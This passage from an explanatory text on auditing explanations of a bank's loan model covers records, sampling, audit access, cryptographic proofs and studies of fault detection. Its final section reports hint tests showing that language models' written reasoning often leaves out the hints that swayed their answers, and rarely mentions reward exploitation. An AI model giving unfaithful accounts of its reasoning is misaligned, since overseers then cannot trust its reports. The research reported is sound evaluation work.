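| A new audience receives the explanations | a test with people from that audience |
| The weekly failure rate exceeds its limit | all technical tests, starting with the group of loans that failed most |
| A complaint reveals a false reason | that explanation, then similar cases |

The owner also has to decide in advance what happens if the explanations fail. Officers could work for a while with the score alone, as one group did in the bank's test, but the bank would still have to tell refused applicants why they were refused. It could look for the reasons by rerunning the model with one input changed at a time, and have an officer check each refusal letter. In the United States, these steps would not be enough to establish the principal reasons, so the bank might have to stop using the model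 for new decisions until it could identify them reliably.

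## Whether an outsider can check the explanations

All the tests in the bank's release file rely on the bank's own employees. A supervisor who looks into an applicant's complaint has to check the explanation from outside the bank. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues place liability for a system's decisions after such a check, once an audit has established whether the system follows the applicable rules.

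An outsider can ask three separate things about the refused applicant's list:

- Reproduction: does the same calculation give −0.12, −0.09 and +0.03 again?
- Fit: do these numbers describe the model that refused her?
- Delivery: is this the list she received?

A "yes" to one of these questions is little evidence of a "yes" to the others. The bank could reproduce the list exactly from an archived model even if a newer version had made the decision. It could also explain the right model correctly but print another applicant's reasons in her letter.

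### What the bank has to record

| Record | Needed for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | reproduction, fit | The auditor explains today's model and cannot tell an old error from the effect of retraining |
| Input as the model received it | reproduction, fit | The bank has since corrected the missed payment, so the rerun no longer returns −0.09 for it |
| Reference data | reproduction | The average debt ratio has risen since, so the practice model returns −0.09 instead of −0.12 |
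| Method settings and software version | reproduction | LIME with 1,000 altered copies returns different coefficients from LIME with 5,000 |
| Random seed | reproduction | Two LIME runs differ, and nobody can say whether chance or a fault is responsible |
| Score and explanation as computed | all three | The auditor has nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Letter as sent, with the date | delivery | The auditor can check the calculation but not what the applicant read |

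The random seed is the number that starts the software's random generator, so the same seed produces the same altered copies. Even then, two computers may round differently, so the bank should state in advance how large a difference still counts as a match (for example, 0.001).

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on generative AI in *Who is Responsible?* and found that inconsistent documentation makes it hard to compare one release of a system with the next. They list versioned artifacts (files whose exact version is recorded) among the priorities for research.

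A version number is only useful if it refers to the right file. Before each model goes into service, the bank could compute a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and lodge it with the supervisor. An auditor who later receives "version 7" can then check that its fingerprint matches the one lodged. To connect that file to the refusal, she also needs a log that shows which version scored which application, and running the old input through the model should return 0.42 again.

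The bank's archive cannot fully show what refused applicants received, because it only records what the bank's system stored. The auditor should therefore ask some of these applicants for their letters and compare them with the archive. This check takes little effort, and even full access to the model cannot replace it.

### How many explanations to check

If the records are complete, the auditor can check the reproduction of any explanation outright, by rerunning it and comparing the results. She doesn't need to rerun them all. If a share $p$ of the explanations is wrong and she checks $n$ at random, her chance of catching at least one is

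$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$, this first exceeds 95% at $n = 299$. If the error rate is 0.1%, she needs 2,995 checks.

If 1% or more of the explanations were wrong, 299 checks would probably find at least one error. A lower rate could go undetected, and at a bank that refuses 2,000 people a day, a rate just below 1% still means almost 20 wrong explanations a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws the sample herself from a complete list of refusals, and that a check never misses an error. If a check recognises a wrong explanation only half the time, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299.

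Knowing where errors are likely to be reduces the number of checks far more than any refinement of the formula. Suppose all the errors are in large loans, which make up 5% of refusals. An overall error rate of 1% then means a rate of 20% among refused large loans, and 14 random checks in that group are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

These checks test only whether the software returns the same list again. A false explanation can be perfectly reproducible, and it is much harder to check whether an explanation fits the model.

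### Why one refusal cannot confirm a local explanation

Suppose the bank explains that its model refuses applicants with a debt ratio above 50% and at least one missed payment. The applicant has a ratio of 55% and one missed payment, so her refusal fits this rule, but it would fit a rule about her income just as well. Testing the bank's rule requires other applicants' results. An operator can supply explanations that misreport its model, and an applicant who sees only her own letter cannot tell.

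Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases an auditor would need. They treat a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the case $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to behave like the model $f$ inside the region. In the example, the region contains everyone the rule covers, and $g_x$ always answers "refuse". The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which this is wrong:

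$$L(x)=\Pr\left[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\;\middle|\;x'\in R_x\right]$$

If the model approves 8 of every 100 applicants the rule covers, the local loss is 0.08. The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, such as 0.10, and tries to estimate what share of the bank's explanations have a loss at or above $\gamma$.

The auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each. She cannot choose the cases or look inside the model. Applicants who pooled their letters would be in roughly this position, although the letters would also have to state the region, which they seldom do. The theorem covers models that give yes-or-no answers, and it requires data with at least one continuous input, such as a debt ratio.

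How well the auditor can do depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of all cases that any explanation's region covers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of her two tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share. If the number of cases is no more than

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, then for every way of auditing there is some model and some explanation method for which her estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being inaccurate. The proof also assumes that $\lambda$ is smaller than the square of the second tolerance. For small tolerances, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

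If the tolerances are 0.01 and each region covers one case in a billion, the constants from the proof imply that 73,000 cases are too few. The true requirement is probably far higher, since an auditor would need a billion random cases to get an average of one in a given region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that regions that small can arise in a simple example, where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives a different output on the middle one. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This limit is one case in nine with three inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty.

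The spheres are artificial, and the paper does not measure the locality of real explanation methods on real data. It argues informally that explanations of images are extremely local, because the heatmap for one photograph gives almost no information about the next. The lower bound is also a worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be easier to audit than the bound implies.

For tables with few inputs, the news is quite good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, a method that returns rules like the one above, can give explanations that people can audit on such data. They also describe an auditing procedure that splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half against the cases in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

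$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the one for the share. Halving the size of the regions doubles the second term.

Suppose each of the bank's rules covers 2% of applicants and the auditor has 10,000 cases. Each rule from the first half then applies to about 100 applicants in the second half. If the model approved 8 of those 100, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the loss is above 0.10. But she could easily spot a rule that was wrong 30% of the time.

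The authors stress that passing this audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. An explanation whose region contains only the applicant has a loss of zero but is worthless. The audit doesn't work for SHAP, because SHAP states neither a region nor a local classifier. An auditor who has only the bank's list can confirm that −0.12, −0.09 and +0.03 add up to the gap of −0.18, but any three numbers with that sum would pass the same check.

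*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that both auditing researchers co-wrote, examines whether such explanations tell us anything about a complex model. It notes that theoretical guarantees for local post-hoc methods exist only for simple decision functions. A bank that wants outsiders to be able to check its explanations therefore has another reason to prefer a model with few inputs and simple behaviour.

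### What more access adds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give auditors more access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access lets auditors see the whole model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

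The table applies these distinctions to the bank's explanations.

| The auditor has | Reproduction | Fit | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations only | no | can expose false rules if their regions are large | only with letters from applicants |
| Queries to the model | yes for LIME, given the input, settings and seed | can test individual claims | no |
| The full model | also for methods that need its internals | can also scramble the weights or inspect the formula | no |
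| The full model, data and logs | yes, including SHAP's reference group | can also confirm which version decided | yes, with letters from applicants |

An auditor who can choose the model's inputs doesn't have to wait for rare cases to turn up in a sample. To test the rule about debt and missed payments, she can make up 299 random applicants whom the rule covers. If the model refuses them all, she can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of such applicants. However, some of her made-up applicants may be unlike anyone who would ever apply.

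An auditor can check almost everything about a model with three inputs by querying it. For example, 30,300 queries cover every combination of 101 debt ratios, six numbers of missed payments and 50 income levels. With twenty inputs and ten values each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. Casper and colleagues object to purely black-box audits partly because auditors cannot try every combination and have to guess which inputs matter. Much of their evidence comes from large language and image models, so the objection applies less strongly to a small loan model.

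They also argue that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable, and that white-box access helps by allowing gradient-based methods. This argument is weaker because the two gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' comparison showed little agreement on which pixels mattered. A better reason to want the weights is that the auditor can run tests that are impossible with queries alone, such as scrambling the model to see whether the explanations change.

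*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because, it argues, the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the system that makes the real decisions. She can test this by resubmitting old applications and comparing the new scores with those in the log.

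*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts logs, data and deployment records as audit evidence alongside tests, all to be weighed against a claim specified beforehand. Different people hold this evidence. In the bank's case, for example, the applicants have the letters. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

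Papers define the levels of access differently, so the label in an audit report can mislead readers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and configuration but neither the weights nor the training data. The typical case is a company that uses another firm's model. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a language model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) as grey-box information, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sometimes includes it under black-box access. An auditor should therefore list what she saw, because a system could pass a "grey-box audit" without her looking at any logs.

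### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies restrict access mainly to protect their trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* attributes growing secrecy about data and model design to competition between AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion. A bank similarly worries that a competitor could copy its scoring model and that applicants could learn to game it. A bank that bought its model may not have the weights to show an outsider.

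Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests without being able to copy the model's weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. One physical safeguard is a secure room on the developer's premises. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards include confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

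An auditor could still use these interfaces to reconstruct the weights by combining certain harmless-looking answers, and making the interfaces both flexible and secure remains an open research question. Casper and colleagues reasonably point out, though, that developers already trust these secrets to employees whom competitors regularly try to hire, so a supervised auditor who is bound to secrecy may be a smaller risk. For a bank whose supervisor already sends inspectors, a rerun on the bank's own computers is probably the simplest arrangement.

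Privacy would be a reason to limit access even if the bank published its model. To reproduce a SHAP value, the auditor needs the reference group, which consists of other people's financial records. Sharing only averages doesn't always protect those people. If 100 applicants have an average debt ratio of 0.350 and the average without one of them is 0.348, that applicant's ratio must be 100 × 0.350 − 99 × 0.348 ≈ 0.55. Reproduction also requires the bank to keep every input for years, and somebody could steal that personal data. The bank can reduce both risks by letting auditors work with the records on site and deleting them once nobody can challenge the decision.

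*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes another way to answer an auditor, in which the company computes the answer privately and releases it with a proof that the computation was correct. The bank could then prove that its average debt ratio was 0.35 without showing anyone's file. An auditor could still combine several exact averages to work out one person's ratio.

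### Proving the calculation without showing the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that reveals nothing about its model's weights but prevents the bank from secretly changing them later. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation with those weights was correct, without revealing them.

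The system explains decisions with LIME, in these steps:

1. Before any application arrives, the bank commits to the weights and to a secret random number. The model's general structure is public.
2. For each application, the software combines the secret number with a public one and generates the altered copies from the result, so the bank cannot pick copies that suit the case.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
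4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced both the decision and the outputs for the altered copies, that LIME's linear formula fits those outputs, and that the explanation lists the formula's largest coefficients.

Fitting the formula inside a proof would be slow, so the proof only confirms that the finished fit is good enough. LIME looks for coefficients $w$ that make

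$$P(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$$

as small as possible, where $X$ holds the $n$ altered copies and $y$ the model's answers. The second term pushes minor coefficients to zero and keeps the explanation short. For problems of this type there is a companion quantity $D(v)$ that can never exceed the smallest possible $P$. If the bank can produce a $v$ with $D(v)=0.050$ for a fit with $P(w)=0.052$, the fit is at most 0.002 worse than the best one.

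Yadav and colleagues measured the computing resources required on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. They used a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, didn't explicitly split the work between processors, and generated 300 altered copies per explanation. BorderLIME, their variant of an earlier method, first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

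| Model | Method | Making the proof | Checking it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Small neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Small random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Small random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

An applicant's phone can check a proof, but producing the proofs would take the bank much more computing time. At 2,000 refusals a day, one such server would need about 67 hours to produce LIME proofs for the forest for each day's refusals. If the bank had kept the inputs and random numbers, it could instead produce proofs only for an auditor's random sample. A sample of 299 would take about ten hours.

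These times are for networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six trees, which are far smaller than a boosted model with 1,000 deep trees. The networks' weights also had to be rounded to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes existing proof systems as typically slow and memory-intensive, even for much simpler calculations.

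A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME describes the model well. Two runs with different random numbers could give the applicant two different main reasons, each with a valid proof. The proof doesn't check her data, so it would certify an explanation based on a clerical error. If the bank turns the list into an ordinary letter, the proof covers the list but not the letter's wording. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP, so this bank would have to change its explanation method.

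The largest gap is that Yadav and colleagues assume the developer trained the model honestly, and they state that their system cannot protect against a corrupted model. To close this gap, the bank would need a proof of training, which shows that a committed model came from a committed dataset through a stated procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) sets out such a proof for XGBoost, which brings the idea closer to the models that lenders use. *ZK-Value* (2026) offers a related proof for Shapley-style scores of how much each training record contributed. Neither proof shows whether the data were fair, so a model trained exactly as stated on decades of discriminatory lending would pass.

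These proofs add little for a supervisor with access to the bank's computers, who can get the same assurance in seconds by rerunning the explanation on the fingerprinted model. They are more valuable to the applicant, who will never have that access. She would still depend on someone else to test whether the committed model treats people like her fairly.

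## Whether explanations help auditors find faults

A supervisor could reproduce every figure in the applicant's list and still not know whether the model treats people fairly. Suppose the model also takes 0.20 off the score of anyone from one district, where 2% of applicants live. Everyone else then gets +0.004 for their district, because the deduction slightly lowers the average they are compared with. The applicant's list would be accurate, but this figure would come last in it, and few auditors would investigate it.

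### Planting a fault

Researchers can test whether explanations help by building a model with a known fault and asking auditors to judge it. They randomly choose which auditors get explanations and which see only the model's outputs. The test must also include sound models, because otherwise an auditor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The two results that matter are the detection rate (the share of faulty models auditors flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models they flag).

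In a hypothetical test, auditors flag 40% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones without explanations, and 60% and 30% with them. Detections and false alarms both rise by 20 percentage points. If one model in ten is faulty, auditors reviewing 100 models would flag 4 faulty and 9 sound ones without explanations, and 6 faulty and 27 sound ones with them. The explanations would mostly have made the auditors more likely to flag any model, whether faulty or sound.

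A strict test also requires auditors to identify the fault, since they could reject a faulty model for an irrelevant reason. Whether they know beforehand what kind of fault to expect also matters.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

The best-known study of this kind is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022). A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but has no meaningful connection to the task. The researchers planted three, using a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. In X-rays of children's hands, for example, they pasted the tag only onto images from the pre-puberty class, so a network could learn to identify that class from the tag instead of the bones.

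The researchers trained a small network and a larger one, ResNet-50, on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the class linked to that signal. They counted it as sound if no signal did this for more than 10%.

They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps from four attribution methods, TCAV, and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by collecting example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affects the model's error on a given image.

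Before involving people, the researchers compared heatmaps using a visual similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, and a map of the signal alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
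| Faulty and sound models on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they largely missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for models that correctly ignored it, which could cause false alarms.

The middle row covers the case of an auditor who has only ordinary images, and high similarity there means that the faulty model looks normal. For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.40, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But an auditor normally has no sound version of the model to compare it with, and would also need to know how much the heatmaps of two sound models differ.

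In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some participants learned in advance which signals the model might be using. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
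|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that with one, only participants using TCAV rejected the faulty model. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated them equally. But the faulty model still got a 3, the middle of the scale, and an undecided auditor wouldn't stop a release. Influence functions made people doubt both models. Median ratings also don't show what share of people found the fault.

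### Why auditors missed what they did not suspect

All three kinds of explanation depend on the auditor choosing the right thing to examine. With heatmaps, she has to open an image that contains the tag and ask about the class linked to the tag. If one image in 100 has the tag and she opens 50 at random, her chance of seeing it is $1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%$. She then has to realise that the highlighted tag is a problem.

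With TCAV, the auditor chooses which concepts to test. The researchers tested parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, but they detected the model's reliance on a tag only when they tested the tag itself. Influence functions likewise exposed this reliance only if the auditor started from a tagged image. A common quality measure for influence functions, the share of top-ranked training images from the correct class, even improved when the model was faulty.

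Software could in principle propose the concepts, as a method called ACE does by cutting images into segments. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation picked out the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. Blur is especially difficult for heatmaps because it is a property of a region, not an object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation reveal unknown spurious signals, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". An audit can succeed only if the signal is present in the explanation and people notice it, so a score for the explanations cannot replace a user study.

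A loan model is easier to audit in one respect, because its inputs have names and an auditor can read them all. If "district" is on the list, she can ask why, but she may not realise that a harmless-looking input stands in for something else.

### Auditing biased models

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested explanations of models that were biased either directly, by using a protected characteristic such as gender, or indirectly, through a proxy that carries similar information. Explanations significantly helped people recognise direct bias but had no significant effect on how fair they thought the indirectly biased model was. Explanations alone also made participants' decisions less equal between men and women, so people could apparently recognise that a model was unfair and still follow it.

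The type of explanation also matters. In *Explaining Models* (2019), people's fairness ratings differed more between cases affected by a model's bias and unaffected cases when they saw local explanations rather than global ones. An auditor would want this larger difference, but she would have to open an affected case first. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), on models that detect hate speech, includes a small study in which people looked for bias. They did better when one method showed only how much each word mattered than when it also showed the direction of each word's effect. Both versions contained the same attribution pattern, so a test of the numbers would probably not have shown which version helped more.

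Extra information can make faults harder to detect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

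The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. The first group saw a profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and similar past candidates. All of the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

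Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model as unfair. The experiment is therefore evidence against padding an explanation with irrelevant detail, not against such scores. It also included no fair model, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. Uninformative explanations can also do harm. In the human experiments that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, they left people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

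*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. In a simulated parole task, 48 people without expert training decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, and were marginally fairer than with recommendations only. However, a random number generator produced the bias figures, so there was no real fault to detect. The display also showed a fairness measurement, which most explanation methods don't provide.

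### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

These experiments mostly use simple or artificial faults. An evaluation by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, first published in 2022, used real American credit records from 2009 to 2017. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report the updated results for tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. The credit models ranged from a logistic regression to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

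Nobody knew the correct explanations for these models, so the researchers compared the inputs each tool named with inputs picked at random and with others closely correlated with the named ones. For adverse action notices, the American term for letters that tell people why a lender refused them or charged them more, they ran two main tests:

- They looked for other applicants with similar values for the named inputs. If the tool was right, the model should tend to refuse them too.
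- They changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It should fall further than after the same kind of change to random or correlated inputs.

Some tools passed, but others did no better than random inputs, so a lender using one of those could have done as well by choosing its reasons at random.

The evaluation of fair-lending diagnoses was similar. Each tool attributed a disparity between groups, such as racial groups, to certain inputs. The researchers then gave both groups the same distribution of those inputs and measured how much of the disparity disappeared. A large part disappeared with the inputs identified by the better tools. Again, some tools did no better than choosing inputs at random.

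The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models. Tools that did well in these tests also tended to agree with one another, especially once the researchers allowed for correlated inputs. For instance, one tool may name mortgage payments that were 30 days late as the main reason, while another names payments that were 60 days late, but both are measures of mortgage delinquency. Some of the disagreement between explanation methods may therefore be less serious than rankings of single inputs suggest.

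Correctly identifying the inputs that contributed most to a disparity did not lead directly to a way to reduce it. When the researchers followed companies' recommendations to drop the few largest contributors, fairness did not significantly improve and predictions became significantly worse. Automated searches that optimised accuracy and fairness together found much better alternatives, probably in part because they consider many inputs at once.

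Blattner, Stark and colleagues conclude that no tool is best for every task. A lender has to choose a tool for each legal duty, and how it sets the tool up matters as well as whether it picks, say, SHAP or LIME. The comparison with random inputs is probably the most useful part for our bank, which could run it on its own model without knowing the true explanation. If improving the four inputs named in a letter raised a refused applicant's score by 0.05, and improving four random inputs raised it by the same amount, the bank should not send the letter.

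The study's authors acknowledge its limits. The models were less refined than those lenders use, and the comparisons are relative, so a tool that beats random inputs may still miss the most important one. The data provider had hidden the names of some inputs, so they could not test the reasons in the wording applicants would read.

### When a regulator should ask a narrower question

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a lender that builds a complex model and a regulator who sees only a simple linear summary of it. The summary can include only a few inputs, so the regulator has to choose which ones. A general explanation uses the inputs that best summarise the model's behaviour on average. A targeted explanation uses those most closely related to the regulator's concern.

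The district example shows why general and targeted explanations can differ. Suppose minority applicants are a tenth of all applicants, and 15.5% of them live in the penalised district, compared with 0.5% of other applicants. The penalty then lowers the minority group's average score by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 relative to the others. Across all applicants, the district produces a standard deviation in scores of only about 0.03. If the debt ratio produces one of 0.15, a general explanation limited to one input will show the debt ratio, while a targeted one will show the district.

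Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the idea on credit records, using a boosted model with more than 500 inputs. Without regulation, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator set limits based on a general explanation, the gap fell to 0.9 points, and with a targeted explanation it fell almost to zero. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

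A targeted explanation therefore works better when the regulator can state the concern precisely and a few inputs capture most of it. It can also address concerns other than discrimination. In a second application, the regulator wanted credit scores that would hold up in a bad economy, and the targeted explanation used inputs whose link to repayment changed with economic conditions. Requiring a simple model can be better if the lender's and regulator's aims differ greatly, or if the difference is hard to detect with a few inputs.

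For the same reason, targeted questions are less useful for finding unknown faults. A regulator who asks only about race will probably miss that a model penalises people with a particular type of phone. It would make sense to ask targeted questions about known risks and keep some time for an open-ended search, while expecting less from the search.

### Explanations and direct tests of outcomes

An auditor can find many of these faults without an explanation by comparing the model's results for different groups. A table of the bar exam model's predictions would have shown that it expected every Black man to fail, including those who did pass, and everyone else to pass. Correll and colleagues note that a chi-square test, a standard check for whether two things are related, would have revealed the reliance on race and gender. Studies that give explanations to some auditors and outcome tables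 to others are hard to find, but there is little doubt that the tables would work better for a fault like this one.

Outcome tests also find bias through proxies, which people in the 2023 experiment missed. If the bank approves 61% of one group and 52% of another, with 1,000 applicants in each, the margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely cause. The result does not depend on whether the model used ethnicity, a district or a combination of twenty inputs, or on whether SHAP is faithful.

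These tests require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, and lenders may not hold that information. To compare error rates, she also needs to know who would have repaid, which the bank seldom learns about people it refused. A gap in approval rates doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in their ability to repay.

The auditor also has to think of the right groups to compare. Nobody would have compared error rates for X-rays with and without a tag before noticing the tag. But an outcome test on data from somewhere else can sometimes catch a fault nobody suspected. At a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the bone-age model would probably have been much less accurate on children in the pre-puberty class, so the auditor would have known the model had a fault even if she didn't yet know the cause.

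That is where an explanation becomes more useful, because she now knows which cases to open. SHAP suits this task well, because the difference between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum of the differences in their average attributions:

$$\bar f_A-\bar f_B=\sum_i\left(\bar\phi_{i,A}-\bar\phi_{i,B}\right)$$

If minority applicants score 0.04 less on average, the breakdown might attribute 0.03 of the gap to the district and 0.01 to the debt ratio. The auditor can then ask the bank why it uses the district. She should test the breakdown before relying on it, because *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (2025) warns that biased data may produce biased explanations. Also, when inputs are correlated, the breakdown can split one input's effect among several or attribute it to the wrong one. She can test it by giving every applicant the same district, rerunning the model and seeing whether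 the gap shrinks to about 0.01.

Explanations can also help when there are no outcomes to compare. A new loan model has no record of defaults yet, and a single complaint is too small a sample for a statistical test. If the attribution list for the disputed decision includes gender, and rerunning the model with only the gender changed reverses the decision, the auditor has found direct bias without comparing groups.

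Once the bank has changed the model, however, the auditor should check the outcomes again. Even if the district no longer appears in any explanation, the retrained model may be inferring it from the branch where people applied, and the approval rates would still show the gap.

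## Explanations of language models judged by the same criteria

Suppose the bank adds an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The assistant reads the applicant's bank statements and letters, looks up her employer online, and recommends that the loan officer reject her application. This recommendation is based on thousands of words, rather than the three named inputs that produced the score of 0.42.

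The bank could get an explanation in three ways. The officer could read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many language models write out before they answer. She could ask the assistant for its reasons afterwards. Or specialists could analyse the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while it processes the file.

Feature attribution is a poor fit for this task. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. If the file has 10,000 tokens and the recommendation has 300, a complete attribution contains more than three million numbers. A single number also means little on its own. In "has never missed a payment", the word "missed" helps the applicant only because of "never".

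Tool use also makes the assistant's recommendations harder to explain. If the assistant looked up the wrong employer, an attribution for its recommendation might highlight a sentence about that company's bankruptcy, even though the mistake was in the search. Methods such as LIME rerun the model on altered inputs, and a small alteration might lead the assistant to run a completely different search. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, expects decisions to become more opaque as language models plan, remember and use tools.

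### The hint test

Researchers can test written reasoning by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate is

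$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test with six types of hint on questions from two standard benchmarks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

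Young repeated the test with 498 questions and similar hints on twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including releases from early 2026. The five added-text hints changed 10,276 answers, and an AI judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained only about 7% of the variation.

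Young also measured acknowledgement by searching the reasoning for keywords, then sending only the unclear cases to three AI judges.

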